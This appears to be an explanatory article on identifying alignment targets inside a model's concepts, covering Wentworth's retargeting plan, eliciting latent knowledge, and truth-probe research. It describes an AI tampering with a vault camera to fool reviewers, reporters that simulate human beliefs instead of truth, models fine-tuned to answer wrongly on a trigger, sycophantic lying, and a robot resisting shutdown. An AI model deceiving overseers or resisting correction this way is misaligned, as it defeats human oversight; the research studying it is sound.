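# Identifying alignment targets from a model's internal concepts

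## The idea of choosing a goal from a model's own concepts

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them want. An alignment target is what an AI should pursue, such as human values or the intention of the person giving it instructions. Most current methods try to instil a target through rewards. People or automated graders score a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of the outputs that score well. A smaller body of work, most of it on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, explores an alternative in which developers would let a model learn about the world by whatever method works, look inside it for the concepts it has formed, and make one of those concepts its goal.

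This idea is appealing because a model trained on a large share of human writing has probably formed internal representations of concepts such as "honesty" or "what this person is asking for", since it would struggle to predict the writing without them. Developers would then have to find the representation of the concept they want and connect it to whatever directs the model's behaviour, which may be easier than teaching the concept from scored examples.

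### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers divide the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means specifying a target that would have good results if a system pursued it. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that target rather than something that happened to coincide with it during training.

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and every maze used in training has a green exit. An agent that heads for green things earns full reward, but in a maze with a green wall, it walks to the wall. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the developers specified the right target and the agent acquired a different one. Now suppose the target is a high rating from human reviewers, and the system adopts exactly that target. The target itself is bad, because reviewers make predictable mistakes and answers that exploit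 those mistakes rate well.

In *Alignment and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Been Kim (2023) distinguishes the technical question of how to encode values in a system from the normative question of which values to encode. Choosing a goal from a model's own concepts is a proposal about the technical question, so people still have to decide what the goal should be.

### Tools for reading and changing a model

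A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers each layer produces for a given input. Four thousand activations in a layer define a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern of activations that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers often find that position along a single direction corresponds to something recognizable, such as whether a sentence has a positive or negative tone.

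A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might run the model on true and false statements, record the activations for each, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they would with a probe. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate a feature and names it.

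Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. The researcher observes how the output shifts. Editing the weights has a similar purpose, but the change persists.

### "Just Retarget the Search"

The version of the idea that later writers build on comes from John Wentworth, whom Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduces as an independent alignment researcher who works on formalizing abstraction. Many alignment schemes, Wentworth observed, are elaborate and come with a remark that they would work better given good interpretability tools. If such tools existed, he argued, developers could use them to align an AI directly. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, gives the procedure in three steps:

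1. Identify the AI's internal concept for the chosen alignment target.
2. Identify the internal search process, meaning the part of the AI that works out how to achieve things.
3. Retarget the search, by rewiring it or setting its input so that it works towards that concept.

Wentworth hopes that a capable AI contains something like the destination field in a satellite navigation device. The device has a routine that finds routes to any destination, so a driver who wants to go somewhere new changes only the destination. One complication is that a good search procedure breaks a problem into subproblems and calls itself on each of them. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth explained that only the goal of the outermost call should change, so that the system can still set subgoals that serve the new goal.

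The procedure rests on two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, in wording that *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) attributes to Wentworth. If so, the AI will learn a concept of human values or of some other usable target. The second assumption is that training produces a general-purpose internal search that accepts different goals. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought this would probably be false of the systems that matter.

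Wentworth wrote that the first step, finding the target, is probably more like "writing our intended target in the AI's internal concept-language" than like looking through a stock of concepts. A model may have no single concept for what a user intends but still have concepts for a person, a request, a wish and an outcome. Someone who understood how the model combines these concepts could compose the target from them, much as a speaker uses a phrase when there is no single word. A target is expressible if one can state it accurately and briefly in concepts the model already has. Wentworth guessed that user intention and human mimicry were more likely to be expressible than human values, but said that settling the question would take a good deal of empirical work.

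He also thought developers would probably have to repeat the retargeting throughout training, starting while the search is only partly formed, because a misaligned AI might otherwise emerge before they retargeted it. The AI would have to handle ontology shifts as well, changes in its concepts that can leave a goal stated in the old concepts without a clear meaning. He did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, so he wanted a target that fails gracefully for that case.

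He claimed that the method "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem" because developers set the goal themselves and do not have to hope that training produces it. This holds only if the structure they select represents the intended target. If they select a closely related concept, such as what users approve of rather than what users intend, they give the AI the wrong goal directly. Some of the difficulty of inner alignment therefore returns as the problem of verification, which is checking that a chosen internal structure means what developers intend, including in new situations. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) raises a related concern, that the relevant concepts may well exist in the model but still be very fuzzy.

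Shah's other objection was that interpretability tools may be imperfect. He preferred schemes such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, because they can benefit from weak interpretability. A debater that can credibly show only that certain neurons are active can still point out that its opponent is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. Retargeting can't use such limited evidence. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these points. He had argued in the post that if the assumptions fail, many rival schemes suffer too, and the system may not be dangerous in the first place. The second argument depends on dangerous intelligence requiring a retargetable search, which nobody has established.

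### The candidate targets

Human values are the most ambitious candidate. An AI with this target would learn what people care about and act to bring it about. Wentworth (2021) calls this ambitious value learning in *The Plan*. The unsolved questions he named included what human values are and what kind of mathematical object could represent them.

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2004, specifies values indirectly. The AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, insofar as their wishes then agreed. One commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) thought such an indirect specification was necessary because how people's values develop under reflection depends on the makeup of human minds, but doubted that a model would form the concept without being taught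 it.

User intention is a more modest target, which many writers call "do what I mean". The AI carries out instructions as the person giving them intended, so a household robot told to clear the desk does not throw away the passport lying on it. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept and support correction, modification and shutdown by those responsible for it. An AI can meet one of these targets without the other. For example, a robot might understand what its owner wants done with the desk and still resist being switched off halfway through.

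An AI whose target is human mimicry does what a human would do in its place. In 2021 Wentworth was thinking of systems trained to imitate people working on the alignment problem for a very long time. Among the strategies he thought might be easier, human mimicry was the main one with no probably fatal flaw that he knew of.

A bounded task is a single limited job with a recognizable end, such as proving a given theorem. Another commenter on the 2025 update considered retargeting an AI to produce mind uploads (computer emulations of human brains) that could later help ban dangerous AI. The commenter rejected this because they expected other developers to cause a catastrophe before the plan made any progress.

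### How Wentworth's plan changed

Wentworth's 2021 plan included only one of these targets. He would sort out the fundamental confusions about what agents are, then build an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. He chose that target because it was the best-case outcome.

He gave up this exclusive focus in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) because he had changed his mind about corrigibility. Until then he had doubted that it was a coherent concept. Lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks, and researchers at MIRI who tried to formalize it had found it incompatible with expected utility maximization, the standard mathematical model of rational choice. He also thought he could get much of the benefit without aiming for corrigibility directly, since people want an AI that lets them correct it, and an AI that had learned their values would do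 so.

As Wentworth understood him, Yudkowsky reversed this last argument in conversation. If people value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to express human values mathematically has to express corrigibility too, so its difficulties are part of that larger problem. Wentworth went back to the MIRI results and found them weaker than he remembered. He also came across an older suggestion of Yudkowsky's that corrigibility might have a simple core, the same for aliens building an AI or for an AI building another AI. All this persuaded him that corrigibility might be a natural concept, but not that it is one.

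He came to the more general conclusion that the main question in deciding what to aim for is which targets can be expressed naturally in an AI's internal language, and that this question is empirical. He thought the answer could come from either a robust mathematical formulation of the target or the discovery of the concept in a trained system. In the same post, he said that this change of view had not affected his daily research, which was still on the theory of abstraction, because he thought any target would require that theory.

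By the following year, the plan no longer named a target. The hopeful scenario in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) is to understand agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to generalize robustly, look through the AI's concepts for a good target, and then retarget the search. Much of the post explains why existing tools could not yet do this. Wentworth's baseline was ROME, a technique that edits a language model's weights to change a stored association. He judged that ROME and its variants do not work robustly because the components they edit are polysemantic, meaning that one component stands for several unrelated things. He attributed the problem to researchers choosing units that are easy to measure, such as neurons, directions, or simple components of a weight matrix, and then assuming that the model's concepts come in the same units.

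He added that if a researcher labels a structure inside a model with an English phrase, someone has to check that the structure matches what a reader takes the phrase to mean. He would have preferred a mathematical description of the human concept as well.

*The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes the first serious attempt to use the theory, an image editor that Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell worked on for three to four months. The editor was meant to change natural latents inside an image-generating network. A natural latent is a variable that explains all the dependence between the parts of a system and can be recovered from each part alone. Wentworth and Lorell hoped these variables would match human concepts well enough for a user to move, for instance, one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake because it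 also taught them little. By then he had largely given up a hope from 2022, when he gave 40% odds that within a year or two the field would mostly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He put the chance of a good outcome below one half, whereas in 2021 he had rated his plan's chance of working in time at better than even.

The 2025 update, posted on 31 December 2025, keeps the outline. Wentworth writes these posts around the end of each year, so this is the current statement of the plan as of October 2026. He and Lorell have moved their main effort beyond natural latents and are looking for the next result to build on. They separate the question of which abstractions suit the physical world from the question of how a network comes to represent them, and they describe the second as much more wide open. Anyone looking for an alignment target inside a model would most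 need an answer to the second question.

### Goals selected from learned knowledge

Wentworth's procedure belongs to a family of approaches that Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, described in January 2024 and named "goals selected from learned knowledge". In each approach, the system first learns a wide range of representations, and people then select some of them as its goals.

Herd gave two examples besides Wentworth's. The first is Steve Byrnes's 2023 "plan for mediocre alignment", which applies to a reinforcement-learning agent with a critic, a component that estimates how good a situation or plan is. Developers prompt the agent to think about human flourishing, record the resulting internal state, and strengthen the connections from that state to the critic's representation of "good". Because the critic controls the agent's decisions, human flourishing, as the agent understands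 it, becomes its most important goal. In the second example, developers give a goal in plain words to an agent built on a language model. This requires no interpretability, since the words identify the concept. Neither method requires the general-purpose search that Wentworth assumes.

To explain the contrast with rewards, Herd imagined teaching an alien what "kindness" means. If the teacher can only show examples, the alien may learn a related concept instead, such as charity in a disparaging sense. A teacher who can read the alien's mind can wait until it thinks of roughly the right thing and signal "that one". Training with rewards is like teaching by example, because it has to shape a representation of the goal from outside, through a single number that reflects how good an outcome was. A model that learns by predicting its data receives a much richer signal, so it should have better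 representations to choose from.

Selecting a goal from a model's learned knowledge is not sharply separate from training by reward. Developers usually apply rewards to a model that has already learned a great deal from prediction, and the rewards may do little more than pick out a concept the model already has. If so, training by reward also selects a goal from learned knowledge, though the developers do not see which concept they have selected. Herd did not count constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, as selecting a goal from learned knowledge. The principles draw on concepts the model has learned, but they take effect through reinforcement learning.

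He made only limited claims for the approach. It works only if developers can stop training after a system has learned enough but before it becomes dangerous. He thought they probably could, because deep networks learn fairly predictably. People could still choose badly. What a representation means in practice can change whenever any part of the network keeps learning, and he expected some risk, even with advanced interpretability, that a model's understanding of human flourishing would diverge from ours. For that reason he expected developers to keep the ability to modify their systems, and he favoured corrigibility or "do what I mean, and check with me" as a first goal, partly because a simpler target should be easier to identify.

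## When an internal representation is the concept we mean

Researchers have studied verification most closely for the concept of truth, where they can check a probe against statements they already know to be true or false. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers for human values or corrigibility, so truth is one of the easier cases.

### Three conditions

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent the truth of a statement. Whether the direction does represent truth depends on three conditions: decodability, use and agreement.

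A concept is decodable if a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell cases where the concept applies from cases where it doesn't by reading only the activations. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC. For a probe that detects truth, this is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks the false statements above the true ones. The score holds only for the kinds of statement the researchers tested.

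A model uses a representation if changing only that representation changes the model's behaviour as a change in the concept would. If the researcher shifts the activations for "Paris is in France" towards the false end of the truth direction, the model should deny the statement and reason as if it were false. A direction found by a probe with a perfect score can fail this test, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Use matters for retargeting because a planner relies on the model's predictions of each plan's outcome. If those predictions don't involve the chosen representation, it is a poor guide to which plans achieve the goal.

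To tell whether a representation agrees with the intended concept, researchers have to test it against rival concepts. If the intended concept and a rival have the same value on every example, a high probe score is equally good evidence for both. The representation agrees with the intended concept if, for each of the nearest rivals, the probe's readings follow the intended concept in situations where the two concepts differ. For example, "this statement is true" has the rival "most people believe this statement", and the two differ only on common misconceptions and little-known facts.

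An internal representation doesn't have to match our concept exactly. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth argued that an approximation is fine for practical purposes as long as it is robust, and that the trouble comes from approximations that break down completely in some kind of situation. A truth probe that is slightly unreliable everywhere might therefore be acceptable, but one that fails only on statements that fool people would not be.

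### The diamond in the vault

The best-known illustration of a failure of agreement is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI runs the security system of a vault containing a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look good.

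To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report facts like this one. The obvious approach is to add a second output to the network, called the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

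Christiano and his co-authors describe two very different reporters that could result. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network has a variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. One reporter, the direct translator, searches these points for the diamond and reports which of the person's options its location falls under. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

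| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Among the training scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and people can tell from the video | No | No | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the camera, after undetectable tampering, still shows it | No | Yes | No |

Training reduces the reporter's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels people gave. In every training scenario the person is right, so the truth, the person's belief and the label all match. The two reporters therefore have the same loss. If people mislabel some scenarios, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

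Richer data does not obviously help. Christiano and colleagues considered asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. A reporter that imitates the people watching would get some of these answers wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate the best inference a human could make, by checking for every trick that a human operator might think of. This reporter would fit the new labels and fail only when the AI exploited something outside human understanding, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors. Developers could extend human understanding with AI research assistants, but the reporter could still fail when the AI exploited something beyond that extended understanding. Explaining what a predictor has learned may also take far more computation than training it.

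Another approach is to penalize the human simulator for how it works internally. It must contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity should count against it. But if the predictor's network is very large, translating it can be even more complex. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for a penalty on computing time, because the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They tried to strengthen this penalty by also counting the predictor's computation that the reporter relies on, but found that this could reward a bad shortcut. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it is settled that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. It would then answer "yes" before the robber's decision to steal was settled. The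 Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical to a person. But a reporter could get that reward by adding randomness to its answers.

These are all worst-case arguments, showing that a training method could produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which reporter would result from training. They held methods to a worst-case standard because they wanted ones that keep working however capable the models become.

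The ambiguity remains if developers select a concept by inspection instead of training a reporter. If they look for the representation of "the diamond is safe" using only examples in which the camera works, they could easily pick out the representation of "the camera shows a diamond" instead. If they then made that representation the AI's goal, the AI could achieve it by tampering with the camera.

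### The pointers problem

In the vault example, people at least know what they mean by the diamond being there. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asked what it would mean for an AI to pursue the things people care about in general, including things that exist only in their model of the world.

He models a person as an agent with a world model, which is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. A few of the variables are raw sense data. Most are latent, meaning the agent infers them, and they include trees, cars and other people's happiness. The agent's utility function, which scores how good a state of the world is, takes latent variables as inputs. The agent has to choose actions using its own estimate of the utility, but it wants the utility itself to be high, not the estimate. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a happy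 life, even though they will never find out.

An AI that learns from people's judgements learns about their estimates of the things they care about. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds based on pictures from each. The person gives a low rank to worlds where news pictures show mass graves, but does not notice the killings in worlds where the news missed them. The AI could learn that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. The human simulator also substitutes someone's estimate of a variable for the variable itself. Observing people's choices would not correct this mistake, because no choice can reveal that people care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

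A harder problem is that the variables belong to the person's own model. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but if ghosts don't exist, the AI has nothing to make happy. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. If the AI adopts the person's world model, it inherits that model's errors and predicts badly. If it uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not be defined in it.

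Some concepts have clear counterparts. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognize this pattern, because it helps with prediction.

The pointers problem affects agreement directly, because a researcher can compare a probe's reading f(x) with the intended concept c(x) only if c(x) has a value. It has one for the diamond in every ordinary case, but never for the happiness of ghosts. A concept such as human flourishing may have a fairly clear value in familiar circumstances and none in some that a powerful AI could bring about. A probe might then match everything people currently mean by the concept and still not determine what the AI should do.

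### Searching for truth without labels

Human labels can't separate what is true from what people believe, so one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for truth using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features of a language model to follow this rule.

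Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations for each. The researcher then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word alone no longer separates them. A linear probe converts what is left into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

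(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, and it stops the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5. The method uses no labels. It also does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe by the better of the two readings.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, on topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. These averages exclude one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of the information in the activations. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the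 models. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA was 82.1% with the original prompt and 83.8% with the misleading one.

This is some evidence of agreement, since it separates truth from the answer the model outputs. But it comes from a single model and doesn't separate truth from what a person would believe.

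*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the objective itself does not pick out truth. Any rule h that labels each question 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters, gives a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0, and one of the two probabilities is always 0. Both terms of the loss are therefore 0, so the probe has the best possible loss even if h has nothing to do with truth. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be turned into another that has the same loss and sorts the questions in any way one likes.

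The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, and they ran each method from 50 random starting points. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

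In a more realistic version, the prompts described a character called Alice as an expert at judging reviews and stated a randomly chosen opinion from her on each one. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, on classifying texts by topic, the prompts described Alice's general position without stating her answers. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict her opinion. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected and gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's view emphatically.

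Plots of the activations showed that they still contained the sentiment of the review, but the search had found a different feature that was the most prominent one in these prompts. CCS subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the final word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failure to CCS's implicit assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

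Alice's opinion is a small-scale version of what the human simulator computes. Representing such opinions as well as the facts can help a model predict human writing. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods will also struggle to distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### How truth probes generalize

A probe trained with labels avoids the problem of random features, such as the word "Banana", because they don't predict the labels. But it can still learn an unintended concept that does. Researchers can test for this by training a probe in one setting and applying it in another where the intended and unintended concepts predict different labels.

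In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues consider an AI that is knowledgeable but whose behaviour people can't trust. To create such a case, they fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes on these models, especially in the middle layers, usually still gave the right answer when the model's output was wrong. But the fine-tuning had given the models a simple habit of answering wrongly in one context, and the result may not carry over to a model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training.

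Later work tested probes across different subjects. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues trained probes on three instruction-following models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families and tested each probe on the other datasets. Probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions but generally failed on new tasks. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers concluded that truthfulness has no universal geometry. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity very close to 0, so even a similarity of 0.4 means two probes have quite a lot in common.

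Negation is a useful test because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but changes little of its wording. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that some truth probes fail on negated statements. Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), suspected that these failures depended more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success. That is a low bar for a tool meant to verify a goal.

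Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether a probe tracks truth also depends on which layer it reads. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of this kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they marked true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

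A likely explanation is that the early probes had learned to detect whether the city is in the country named, which for positive statements is the same as whether the statement is true. A true negated statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", names a country that the city isn't in, so a probe for matching would get every negated statement wrong. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for the direction that reverses and 0.1 for the other. The shares were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. Testing only positive statements would not have revealed that the early probes were detecting the wrong concept.

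The same experiments tested harder statements. A probe trained on whether both of two listed cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on a task that required counting over five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction. On arithmetic with three operations, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65. The direction also changed with the wording of the prompt. For simple facts, the direction a probe learned from bare statements was almost at right angles to the one it learned when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. But a probe trained on single-step arithmetic transferred very well to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to assess correctness.

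Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialized truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject may miss the general one. If so, these failures don't show that models lack a general concept of truth. They also give a reason to distrust the usual comparison of angles between probes. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and differences between two probes along the other directions hardly affect what the probes do. Cosine similarity weighted toward the directions where the data vary explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

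Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tested two kinds of lying. For the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to that answer. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so a true one counts as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, barely above chance.

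The low score in the dishonest-person test shows how easily the intended concept becomes unclear. A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0 there, because the labels count true statements as lies. A probe that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations should score close to 1. The probes scored near 0.5, so they tracked neither consistently. They were trained on ordinary text, where a true statement is usually also an honest one and the one that the listener expects, so their training gave them no basis for separating these concepts. A developer would have to decide which concept to look for before testing whether a direction represents it.

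Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it performed well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. So a direction that generalizes across these cases exists, though finding it required examples from every case. They point out that a probe trained this broadly might still miss a new kind of deception. They also found that training a model to be a chat assistant moves the directions for different kinds of statement apart. Probes trained on four of the kinds of statement scored 0.74 on the expert-pressure cases in the original Llama-70B and Llama-8B models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models.

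The general direction was worse at steering the model's answers. In Llama-8B, the researchers added truth directions to the activations while the model answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of a correct answer and an incorrect one. Specialized directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by roughly 5% and 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialized ones, with only the specialized ones influencing the output. They also note that it carries information about sycophancy, which could interfere on purely factual questions. The direction that best tracked truth across domains was therefore not the one that best controlled behaviour, and a developer choosing a structure to serve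 as a goal would want one that does both.

The 2025 and 2026 tests used openly available models with about 2 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models may represent truth more uniformly. Poulis and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or for models trained to reason at length.

### Philosophical standards for representation

Philosophers have studied what it takes for an internal state to represent something, and some have applied this work to language models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a structure should meet before researchers treat it as something like a belief. It should be accurate on questions whose answers one would expect the model to know, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

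The truth-probe experiments show that a representation can meet some of these standards without meeting the others. CCS searches for coherence, but the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues show that coherence establishes little when the other standards aren't met. Single-subject probes are often accurate but not uniform. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues identified was accurate and fairly uniform, but there is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

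A representation of what a human observer would believe could meet most of the four standards. It would be largely coherent, since people's beliefs mostly are, and it could cover every subject. A model that predicts human writing would use it constantly. It would differ from a representation of truth only in accuracy, and only on questions the observer gets wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions that the observer would get wrong but whose answers the researchers know independently.

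Philosophers of mind call a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose horses normally cause a certain mental state in an animal, but a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it too. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the animal makes no mistake when it sees the cow. A satisfactory theory has to allow the state to mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong. Similarly, a direction that responds to both diamonds and convincing pictures of diamonds might represent diamonds and sometimes activate in error, or it might represent the appearance of a diamond and always activate correctly. We can't tell which from a list of the inputs that activate it.

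How the model uses the representation can help settle whether it represents the diamond or only the picture of it. If a high reading leads the model to predict that someone who reaches out will touch something hard, the model is using the representation as information about the diamond. If a high reading affects only its predictions about the video, the picture is the better interpretation. Use is therefore a separate condition from agreement, and also evidence about it.

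David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case, not only its concepts. A model might represent the proposition that the diamond is in the room as its own prediction, as something a guard believes, or as something its user wants. A feature for "diamond" could be active in all three cases. The prompts about Alice contain the same ambiguity, because the activations represented both the sentiment of the review and her opinion of it. A developer who wants an AI to protect the diamond has to find the model's own prediction that it is there.

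Such standards are more useful when researchers turn them into experiments. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* does this for several of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts, using a simple visual learning task. For the vault, researchers could test agreement by staging thefts that leave the camera picture unchanged while a trusted person records where the diamond really is. They would then check whether the representation matched the diamond's location or the picture. They could also change the variables inside the model that represent the theft while leaving the predicted video as it was. If the representation tracks the diamond, its reading should change.

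Passing these tests would rule out the rivals researchers thought of, in situations people can stage. The hardest cases in the vault involve tricks that no person could devise, so no staged theft covers them. Confidence about those cases would have to rest on how the model computes the representation. It would help to know, for example, that the model derives it from variables describing the room and not from the predicted video. Human values are harder still, because researchers cannot determine the right answer to a staged case without relying on somebody's judgement of what is good.

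## Whether models and people form the same concepts

Retargeting assumes that an AI has formed the concept its developers want, or at least the concepts from which they could compose it. The main reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims:

- The world can be summarized. Most details of one part of the world make no difference to distant parts, so a short summary contains nearly everything that helps with prediction.
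- Different learners arrive at the same summaries.
- Ordinary human concepts are among those summaries.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. Gases might have a natural summary while friendship has none, and learners might agree with each other on summaries that people don't use. Developers need all three claims to hold for the concept they want to use as a target.

### Summaries that the physical world supports

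Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a closed box. The molecules collide constantly, and every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Even a tiny initial uncertainty soon makes the individual molecules impossible to predict. The only information that still helps is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which the collisions leave unchanged. In the 2025 update of his plan, Wentworth stresses that this follows from the physics of the gas and doesn't depend on who observes it. Unless they knew the starting state exactly, a person, an alien and a superintelligence would all base their best predictions on the same three numbers.

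He generalizes the example in what he calls the Telephone Theorem: information that travels far through space or time must be approximately conserved. If so, a learner needs to track only the few approximately conserved quantities to predict distant events.

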